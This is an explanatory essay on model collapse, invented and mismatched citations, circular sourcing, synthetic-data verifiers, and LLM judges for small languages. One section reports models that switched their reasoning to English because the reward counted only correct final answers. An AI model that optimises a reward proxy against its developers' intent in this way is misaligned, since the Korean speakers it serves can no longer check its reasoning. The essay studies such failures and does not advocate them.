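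*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this faster loop with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. A pool that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies stood in for the internet. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and wrote 40 one-sentence answers to a question about Bitcoin's future. The researchers then added one answer from each model to the pool. They never retrained the models or deleted the original posts.

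After *t* rounds, the machine-written share of the pool is

$$\frac{3t}{20+3t}$$

It passes half in round seven and reaches 90% by round 60.

The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the numbers for each model's answers and measured how far apart the three averages were. Over 60 rounds, this distance fell from more than 20 to about 5. Early on, the Meta model wrote that the price would stay around $30,000, while the DeepSeek model mentioned PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla. By the end, all three models left out those details and wrote about institutional integration, a growing user base and regulatory decisions in nearly the same words.

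A user who consulted all three models in round 60 would have seen them agree, largely because they had read one another's posts. The experiment did not test whether the answers were true, and the researchers say convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. Some of the convergence might also have happened with human posts, because each model read about ten posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and large random samples from one pool resemble each other more than small ones do. A comparison run with new human posts would have shown how large this effect was. The models also read posts at random, whereas a real search engine ranks pages, and ranking could speed up or slow down the convergence.

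Errors that spread through search should be easier to undo than errors in training data. If the owner of the tea website deletes the article, a chatbot that searches the web will eventually stop finding it, but the Wikipedia article and its copy will remain.

### How people did it before chatbots

Scientists were making weak claims look well supported long before language models existed. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations concerning the belief that a protein called beta-amyloid builds up in the muscles of patients with a particular muscle disease and injures them. Four of the early experimental papers supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four received 94% of the citations to this evidence. Greenberg also found papers that cited an earlier hypothesis as fact. The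 references were real, but a reader who followed them would have got a false picture of the evidence.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" in 2011 for this pattern on Wikipedia. The best-known case began in 2008, when an American student added a joke to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them as its source. By then some people were using the name, so the joke had become partly true as a statement about English, because usage makes a name correct. An invented Greenlandic word could also become correct through use, but repeating a false claim that a tea lowers fever won't make it true.

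### Invented references in research papers

Researchers know most about invented references, because it is much easier to check that a paper exists than that it supports a claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four collections. They searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

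Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because of a misprint or an obscure publisher. The researchers therefore measured the share that failed before chatbots were in wide use and attributed only the later excess to invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology site, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science, law and the humanities. The researchers project 146,932 invented references across the four collections for 2025.

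Most of these references were scattered among real ones in otherwise ordinary papers. The share of papers with only a few missing references rose much faster than the share with at least half missing. When the listed authors matched real people, those people had published 69% more than authors listed on comparable real references, so an invented paper often came with a well-known name.

Moderators and journals removed only some of them. An estimated 79% got past the moderators of arXiv, a site for physics, mathematics and computer science papers, who don't systematically check references. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of those in the preprints remained in the published versions.

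*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares this audit with one that Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the same year. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, and the problem was growing quickly:

| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The two audits find the same trend but different rates. The Lancet figures work out at roughly six invented references per 100,000 in 2025, if papers that year had an average number of references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 270 per 100,000 in August 2025 for PubMed Central, a large archive of journal papers in medicine and biology. The Lancet figure will miss some invented references because it counts only those identified as invented. Zhao and colleagues base their estimate on the excess of titles missing from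 databases, which may include real works that the databases don't list. The true rate could be anywhere between these figures.

Computer scientists, who should know the risk best, have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a check of every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

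Later papers may now be citing some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. This could be citation laundering, in which authors copy fake references from earlier papers, but two chatbots with similar training could also invent the same title independently.

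The audit could miss an invented paper once enough others had cited it. When Google Scholar had no record of a work but showed that several papers cited it, the researchers accepted the reference as valid. That is sensible for an old book that no database lists.

### A court order that relied on invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly nonexistent cases. It passed 700 entries before the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the people who filed the false material had no lawyer, but large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent American firm, had acknowledged AI errors in a court filing. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only cases where somebody noticed the problem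 and a court wrote about it.

Usually the judge or the opposing side discovers invented cases before the court relies on them, but not in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia. The wife asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, and the judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers often do in American courts. When the wife appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the lawyer's reply contained 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that the lawyer had used AI but did not establish this.

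Once the judge signed the order, the two cases appeared in an official document. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, but a lawyer or a search tool could have found this one and treated it as evidence that the cases were real. The wife had a strong reason to check the order, but nobody has such a reason when a chatbot tells a resident about an invented ruling on dogs in the park and the resident stops going there.

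### Real sources about the wrong beetle

A mismatched citation is harder to notice than an invented one, because the link works and the book is in the library. Zhao and colleagues believe that mismatched citations are also more common, although they did not measure them.

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers formed in 2023, looks for both kinds on the English Wikipedia. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes one of the group's examples, an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The Wikipedia article contained AI-written paragraphs that cited a German work and a French one. Both existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different creature. To discover this, somebody had to find the works and read them in two languages. Probably few people had looked up this beetle, and fewer still would have opened a German source to check.

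AI translation can separate a true claim from its source. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described the work of the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with chatbots. One draft, about the French family La Bourdonnaye, cited a page of a book for the family's origin. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor and co-founder of the clean-up project, found nothing about the family on that page. Other translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. The translation of an article on the 1879 French Senate election added paragraphs that cited unrelated sources.

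Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, not ones that had already aroused suspicion, so the errors were probably not rare, though a few articles are too small a sample for an error rate. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any of the association's translators who adds more text that its sources don't support after receiving four warnings about it within six months. The association already required translators to check their work against the cited sources. It now also has them run each translation through a second model, which compares it with the original article. That comparison could reveal a swapped source, but not a citation that was already wrong in the original.

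### What five sources are worth

Agreement between sources is good evidence for a claim only if they reached it separately. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters, using the claim's odds, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

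Suppose an independent source would state that healers boil the leaves 80% of the time if they do, and 20% of the time if they don't. Each such source multiplies the odds by 4, so five of them multiply the odds by

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$$

If five sources make the same claim independently, and each multiplies the odds that it is true by 4, a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 100 reaches a probability of 91%. But if four of them copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. The copies therefore leave the odds unchanged, and the probability rises only to 4%.

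Readers often can't tell which of these cases they are in. Suppose each later source copied the first with probability *c* and otherwise looked into the matter independently. The factor for each later source is then

$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}$$

| Chance that each later source copied | Factor for all five sources | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 91% |
| 10% | 294 | 75% |
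| 50% | 20 | 17% |
| 90% | 5 | 5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4% |

With even a 10% chance of copying, five sources multiply the odds that a claim is true by less than a third as much as five independent ones would. With a 50% chance, they are only slightly stronger evidence than two independent sources, which would multiply the odds by 16. Five links in a chatbot's answer are therefore weak evidence for a claim about a folk remedy unless somebody knows where each page got its information.

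### Why thin literatures are most exposed

A few bad pages matter more when there are few good ones. If four websites repeat the claim about boiled leaves and people who know the remedy have written only two pages, the bad pages are two thirds of what a search can find. For a common medicine with 1,000 good pages, four bad ones would be 0.4%. The cryptocurrency simulation began with only 20 posts, so machine-written posts outnumbered human ones after seven rounds. With 20,000 posts, it would have taken 6,667 rounds.

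Large literatures also contain more disagreement. Someone who reads a false claim about aspirin will soon find pages that contradict it, but if a page falsely says that healers in a particular valley boil a plant's leaves, there may be no other page that contradicts it. The few good sources on such a subject may also be hard to tell from invented ones. An out-of-print Greenlandic booklet that a few librarians know about but no database lists looks much like a title that a chatbot made up.

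One advantage of a small field is that its members know one another's work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked for invented references in research on teaching computing. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but replaced all its authors with other prominent scholars in the field. The researchers confirmed that those scholars had not written the paper or published anything together that year. Confirmed invented references at the field's main conference still rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings, so knowing one another's work did not keep them from being published. Similarly, a competent administrator of Greenlandic Wikipedia could recognise nonsense but could not keep up with it.

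### What each check misses

A person or program can check whether a reference exists, whether it supports the claim, and where it got the claim. The last of these is a provenance check.

| Fault | Does the work exist? | Does it support the claim? | Where did it get the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Caught, unless databases already list it | Caught | Caught |
| Mismatched citation | Missed | Caught | Missed |
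| Circular sourcing | Missed | Missed | Caught, if a record survives |
| Mistake in the original source | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Programs can check quickly and cheaply whether cited works exist, so publishers have little excuse not to, but they need to check more than the title. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports an analysis of 100 faulty references from a leading AI conference. About a third were not complete fabrications, and all of them had several wrong details. A search by title alone, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used, would accept the computing paper with the wrong authors.

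In a small field, failing to find a reference is weak evidence that it was invented. In the computing study, the researchers could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. 林 explains that references to works that don't exist can justify the rapid deletion of an English Wikipedia article, but administrators must first rule out typing errors and dead links, and one bad reference is not enough.

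Checking whether a work supports a claim takes much longer, because someone has to get the text, find the passage and understand it. One volunteer has built an AI tool that flags citations that may not support the claim, but Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. For an old account of plant remedies, the checker may need to know the language and the local plant names, and may have to visit an archive to see the only copy. Even a careful check would pass the student's thesis, because the Wikipedia article does say that healers boil the leaves.

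Only provenance checks can expose circular sourcing. Wikipedia makes them unusually easy because it keeps every version of every article. Anyone can find out when a sentence first appeared, who added it and whether the newspaper article now cited for it was published later. A source published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't have taken the claim from ChatGPT, though it may have copied an older mistake. Most other websites don't show their past versions, and a page rewritten from Wikipedia rarely mentions the original.

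Wikipedia's volunteers also check where new text comes from. Since September 2026, the English edition has warned editors who paste text from ChatGPT, Claude or several other chatbots into its visual editor. Editors can keep the text anyway, and they can avoid the warning by retyping it, because the warning relies on hidden information in the pasted text. In France, volunteers are spending December 2026 removing references to 31 AI-generated news sites, one site a day. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) presents a moderation tool aimed at such sites. A list of known sites can't cover new ones, and these 31 are a small part of the 2,187 AI-generated news sites that Wikipedia cites.

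These checks can also remove good information. A healer might dictate a remedy in a minority language and then correct a chatbot's translation of it. A rule against machine-written text would exclude the corrected translation, even though it could be the best source on the subject.

A false claim in an old, genuine book can pass all three checks. The 1920 entry naming the wrong plant passes them if the botanist got the information directly from a healer, and only someone who knows which plant the healers use can correct it.

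## When the automatic checker shares the model's ignorance

A healer who knows which plant a botanist misnamed in 1920 can't read everything that models write about local remedies, so developers leave much of the checking to a program or another model. One model generates many examples, a verifier rejects the bad ones, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. If the filtering works, it can prevent model collapse even when all the new training data is synthetic.

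An automatic checker can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When the researchers generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of them. But when they used the model's own probabilities to choose among the candidates, the chosen answer was that accurate for only 19%, so the probabilities didn't help to find the good answers the model had produced.

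A program can check an eigenvalue exactly, but the verifier for a verb ending or a plant remedy is usually another model, which may be wrong about the same things as the model it checks.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run result for linear regression, as in the earlier example of predicting a tea's strength. The verifier has its own estimate of the right weights, *θ*<sub>c</sub>, which they call its knowledge centre. The developer never sees this estimate, only a yes or no for each example. The verifier accepts an example with features *x* and answer *y* if

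$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The left side is the gap between the answer and the verifier's prediction. On the right, *r* sets how strict the verifier is, and *σ*<sub>c</sub> allows for random noise in the answers.

A model trained on a handful of human examples has large random errors, because another handful would have given different weights. Rejecting answers far from the verifier's prediction reduces this variance in the next model, but if the prediction is wrong, it also adds bias by pulling the model towards the wrong value. One round of filtering therefore helps if it removes more variance than it adds bias. When only a dozen people have described a remedy, the variance is large, so even a mediocre verifier may help at first.

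Over many rounds the bias wins. Let *D*<sub>k</sub> be the average squared distance between the model's weights and the verifier's centre after *k* rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}}+\frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

Here *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1, *p* is the number of features, *σ*² is the noise variance, and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of accepted examples per direction in round *j*. The first term is the starting distance, which shrinks by a constant factor each round. The second is sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The truth affects the bound only through the first model, whose influence fades. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's centre, even if that centre is wrong.

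A single number makes this easier to see. Suppose a model has to learn the average dose of a plant, measured in grams above or below the true average, so that the truth is 0. Individual doses vary with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The verifier's centre is 0.5, and it accepts any dose within 1.3 grams of that. With so many examples per round that sampling noise is negligible, two models with different starting points develop like this:

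| Round | Model that starts at 2 | Model that starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The first model improves a great deal, while the second, which started close to the truth, more than doubles its error. The verifier's acceptance rate rises from 42% to 81% for the first model and from 79% to 81% for the second, so a developer who relied on that rate would think both had improved. A stricter verifier would bring both models to 0.5 sooner, but even the strictest would not bring them to 0.

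This verifier would also reject about a quarter of the doses that real healers use, because they fall outside its range.

In Griffiths and Kalish's chains of learners, the learners' shared expectations eventually replace the original data. Here, the verifier's assumptions replace the data in a similar way. If a verifier treats the Greenlandic suffix *-sima-* as a plain past tense, it will keep accepting sentences that use it that way, and successive models will learn that usage even if the first one used the suffix correctly.

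The proof assumes that each model trains only on the latest accepted examples. Keeping human text in the training data should hold the model closer to the truth, though less so as the share of human text shrinks.

### Did the experiments test a wrong verifier?

Yi and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with a deliberately biased verifier. Over 60 rounds, the model moved to the verifier's centre and away from the true weights. With an unbiased verifier, filtering kept improving the model.

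Their two experiments on real data are better evidence that filtering helps than that a biased verifier does harm. In the first, they trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. The best generator scored 21.2 on a measure where lower scores mean more realistic images, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images became much worse.

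That verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, so the filtered generator benefited indirectly from data it lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the improvement stopped early or even reversed. A developer working on a minority language will usually have the same problem, because the verifier lacks the same text as the model.

In the second experiment, a small language model summarised news articles over 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that overlapped most with summaries written by people. The model's scores rose and then levelled off, whereas without filtering they did not improve. But this verifier needed a human-written answer for every article, and a developer who had such answers for a low-resource domain could simply train the model on them.

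### How good the verifier has to be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Feng and colleagues studied questions with two possible answers. Suppose the model gets a share *p* of them wrong, and the verifier keeps a share *φ* of the correct answers and a share *ψ* of the wrong ones. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, which means that *p* must be below

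$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

In their theory, with unlimited data and errors spread at random, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this limit and perfectly wrong if it is above. Real training is less abrupt, but the formula is a useful way to compare verifiers:

| Verifier | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Highest error rate the model can have |
|---|---|---|---|
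| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Lenient | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Knows nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shares the model's mistake | 40% | 80% | 33% |

The verifier in the last row is worse than no filter. If a model uses *-sima-* wrongly 40% of the time, filtering its examples with a verifier that has the same habit raises the share that are wrong to 57%.

A verifier's overall accuracy can hide this. Because *-sima-* accounts for only part of the language, a verifier could reject nearly all other errors and do well on a general test, yet still favour the wrong use of that suffix. Developers therefore need to measure *φ* and *ψ* on the forms they are worried about, which requires examples that a competent speaker has marked.

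In the eigenvalue experiment, a model trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that produced them, even though it had 50 times as many examples as the original training set. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. Even filtering with a verifier that kept every good answer and about half of the bad ones was enough to beat the original model.

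More surprisingly, Meta's Llama-3 was better at writing news summaries than its predecessor, Llama-2, but worse at choosing which of Llama-2's summaries to train on. Training on the summaries that Llama-3 rated most probable worked no better than training on a random selection, whereas training on Llama-2's own choices did help. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The selection scores were only probabilities, so Llama-3 might have done better if the researchers had asked it to explain what was wrong with each summary. Still, a developer can't assume that the best available model for writing text will also be the best at judging it.

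### Language models as judges of small languages

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts according to written instructions. In Guo and colleagues' English experiments, filtering by a larger model slowed the loss of irregular verbs, but that model had learned from plenty of English. A judge may not know a small language well enough to filter text in it.

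In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) tested language models as judges of text in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Bashkortostan in Russia. Six models wrote short texts, and three open models scored them from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of language. Three native speakers scored 100 of the same texts and largely agreed with one another. The judges' scores correlated with the speakers' at 0.46 on grammar, 0.33 on coherence and 0.16 on correctness of language. The last correlation is too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

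| Model that wrote the text | Language score, judges | Language score, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The speakers put YandexGPT well ahead, while the judges gave their highest score to GPT-2 base, which the speakers ranked fifth. A developer who kept the text with the judges' best language scores would have favoured some of the worst Bashkir. The speakers read only 9 to 11 texts from each of the three larger models, but the gap between YandexGPT and the GPT-2 models was still statistically clear.

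The best counter-evidence comes from Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM scores with experts' scores on 450 answers and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.78. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models from late 2025. They were probably much better judges than the open models that read the Bashkir texts.

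It is still unclear whether the judges could pick out the good answers if all the answers came from one competent model. The answers they scored came from 14 models of very different ability, and a hopeless answer is easier to recognise than a wrong word ending in a good one. More than 84% of the judges' scores were within a point of the expert's, but on a scale from 0 to 5, one point could easily decide whether a filter keeps an answer. Claude also scored only 32 out of 100 on the benchmark's own tests of Mongolian language and culture.

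An earlier stage of this study used a Gemini model to draft questions and answers about culture, which experts then corrected. Gemini 3 Flash took the test, came first and also served as one of the judges. These overlapping roles don't show that its judgements were biased, but the experts' scores are the only check on them that doesn't involve a model.

Automatic judges don't always err in the same direction. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring in ten African languages, native speakers generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.2, and the gap was larger in Yoruba and Zulu. But in earlier research cited in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4 scored too generously when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore not reliably correct them.

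That survey examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in low-resource or multilingual settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Sometimes that language was English, as in a study that used a judge in five languages but checked it against people in only one. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those used judges on text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen of the 33 used judges from a single family of models.

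### When models agree on the same mistake

Researchers can test a judge without native speakers by checking whether it gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges answers known to be correct, so the verdicts should have been the same in every language. Average agreement across 25 languages was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low score is a good reason to distrust a judge, but a judge that is wrong in every language could still score high, as Fu and Liu point out.

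Combining verdicts doesn't reliably help either. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a vote across languages on six datasets. The vote raised accuracy by about one percentage point on four but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.

Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so combining them is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another comparison, of 349 models mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

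Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because some exam questions have a wrong answer key or one especially tempting option. The questions were in English. Models may be even more alike in Greenlandic, since their developers must train on the same few texts, but nobody seems to have measured this.

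Suppose a model and a judge each get 40% of a set of four-option questions wrong, and the judge accepts an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If their mistakes were independent, 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If they failed on the same questions and chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, 29% would be wrong. Running the same check again would not remove these errors, because both models agree on them.

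Kim and colleagues saw the effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key. This judge overrated weaker models because it marked their mistakes correct whenever they matched its own. It also underrated stronger models, since it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

A verifier can also do damage when everything it checks is correct. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes models that learned to solve mathematics problems in languages other than English. The researchers wanted the models to reason in the language of the question, but rewarded them only for getting the final number right.

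They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on problems translated into Korean. With grade-school problems only, it continued to reason in Korean. When they added harder problems, it switched almost entirely to English:

| Training problems | Correct, easier test | Korean words, easier test | Correct, harder test | Korean words, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
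| Grade-school and harder | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |

During training, the model tries many solutions, some of them in English. The English ones succeed more often, so they get more reward and the model produces more of them. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. It also happened on general knowledge questions in Korean, where only 23% of the same model's words were Korean.

The effect depends on the model, not just the size of the language. On the easier problems alone, Llama-3.2-3B went from 83% Ukrainian words to 0.3%, while Qwen kept its Ukrainian. In Thai, Qwen switched to English and Llama mostly did not.

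A Korean speaker who can't read English can't check the reasoning, though someone who only wants the final number may not mind. If the developer reuses the solutions as Korean training data, most of that data will be in English.

An extra reward for staying in the right language almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. The researchers measured language by counting words in each alphabet, which is easy for Korean or Ukrainian. Greenlandic, Danish and English all use the Latin alphabet, so a developer would need a language identifier, and language identifiers make more mistakes with small languages. Even a perfect identifier would accept Greenlandic words in English sentence patterns.

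### Filtering out machine-made text

A developer can try to detect whether a machine wrote a text instead of judging whether the text is good. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector on English text written by people and by 27 language models. They then fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of human and synthetic Wikipedia text without using labels to tell them apart. Text had a higher chance of entering the training set if the detector rated it more likely to be human.

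With this method, the models didn't degrade over nine rounds of synthetic text, while models trained on the whole mixture did. In one of the 12 setups, final perplexity was 26% lower than without the detector, but in the other 11 the difference was between 1% and 7%. When half the mixture was human text, the method worked better than training on the human text alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

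The researchers added human text to the mixture in every round, and these results depend on it because a detector can't recover text that isn't there. Their detector was 95% accurate on text like its training data but only 86% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and a model it had not seen, and nearly everything in a small language would be unfamiliar to it.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection of text instead of single passages. It measures how varied the collection's vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences it contains, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. A collection looks suspicious if it is far from a reference sample of text known to be human.

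The method easily mistakes repetitive human writing for machine output. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents, it flagged 21% of the clean legal ones. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of 100 clean documents reduced this to 4%. The legal texts were filled-in templates, so they are weak evidence about real contracts. They are, however, quite like by-laws copied from the ministry's model texts. The fix requires about 100 documents of the same kind that were certainly written by humans, which may be hard to find in a minority language.

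Myakala and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes too much. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts with machine-made text that filled 70% of the collection, then deleted the most suspicious parts and trained a small model on the rest. Deleting up to 60% did not change how many facts the model learned. Deleting 75% removed two or three of the facts, and the model could not recall them. The machine-made text had done no measurable harm, so this small test found no benefit from filtering to weigh against the lost facts.

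They warn that they have not tested the method on non-native writers, and evidence from LLM judges suggests that these writers are at risk. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, had Japanese readers and six LLM judges rate emails by native writers and by learners. The readers and all six judges rated the learners' emails lower. The judges also distinguished between learners with different first languages, which the readers did not. If a developer kept only highly rated text, the learners' emails would be among the first removed. Minority languages often have many second-language writers, and a dialect with little written text might look just as unusual to a judge.

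Suppose a detector worked as well in Greenlandic as Drayson and colleagues' did on unfamiliar English, with the same error rates on human and machine text. In a collection of 1,000 pages, 300 of them machine-made, it would remove about 258 machine-made pages and 97 human ones. The machine-made share would fall from 30% to about 7%. That is a good result if the 97 human pages resemble the ones that remain, but if they include the only pages in one dialect, the next model will not learn that dialect. Giving suspicious pages less weight instead of removing them, as Drayson and colleagues did, leaves them some chance of inclusion. A Greenlandic speaker could restore the human pages, but would have to read all 355 rejected ones, which would take about seven and a half working days at ten minutes a page.

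## Making a few experts' judgements go further

When only a few people can judge a text, developers have to decide what they most need to learn from those people's limited time. For example, a Greenlandic speaker who spends seven and a half days reading the pages that a detector rejected still knows nothing about the pages it accepted.

Some of the clearest figures on expert time come from law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) estimates that preparing a 250-prompt test would take 125 to 250 expert hours. For *DLawBench* (2026), researchers paid legal experts about $40 to $60 an hour. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours judging answers, which the researchers valued at $48,500, or about $200 an hour.

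Cheaper workers can cost more once unusable answers are discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the English word "they", researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 people they hired online. This raised the price of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate.

### What 300 judgements can show

An expert can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *p* of a model's answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random answers contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the expert finds none, the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

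$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An expert who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore put the error rate below about 1%. At ten minutes an answer, the checking takes 50 hours, whether the model has written 10,000 answers or ten million. If the expert finds 15 errors instead, the estimate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. These calculations assume the expert notices every error. An expert who overlooks one error in five and finds none in the 300 answers can only put the rate below about 1.2%.

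Splitting the same 300 answers evenly among ten dialects gives much less information about each one. Finding no errors in 30 answers only shows that a dialect's error rate is below about 10%, and showing that all ten rates are below 1% would take 3,000 error-free answers and 500 hours. A random sample may also miss a small dialect altogether. If one answer in 200 is in that dialect, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none.

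A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each group. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation, took 100 items from each of three sets of languages, grouped by how much text they have. Each 100 included 25 items from each of four bands of scores given by LLM judges. Most items scored near the top, so a random sample would have contained few bad ones. Three linguists then scored the items without seeing the judges' scores.

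The linguists compared English sentences with the versions a model produced by translating them into another language and back. They did not read the translations in between. If a model wrongly used the Greenlandic suffix *-sima-* as a plain past tense in both directions, the English would come back unchanged and get full marks.

A developer may want experts to check a larger share of the answers where a mistake could do the most harm. Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 answers about plant remedies state a dose. An expert checks 150 of those and finds 15 errors, then checks 150 of the other 9,500 and finds three. Each checked answer that states a dose represents about three in the collection, and each of the others represents about 63, so the estimate for the whole collection is 240 errors, or 2.4%. Without these weights the estimate would be 6% (18 errors in 300), so anyone who samples by risk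 has to record them.

Developers can also send experts only the answers that an LLM judge has flagged. This finds many errors per hour but can't give the overall error rate. If the judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers and the experts find 300 real errors, the other 9,500 might contain no errors or thousands. Mistakes that the judge shares with the model will mostly be among those 9,500. Experts should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If they find no errors in a sample of 100, the 9,500 probably contain fewer than about 280 errors, which is still nearly as many as the experts found among the flagged answers.

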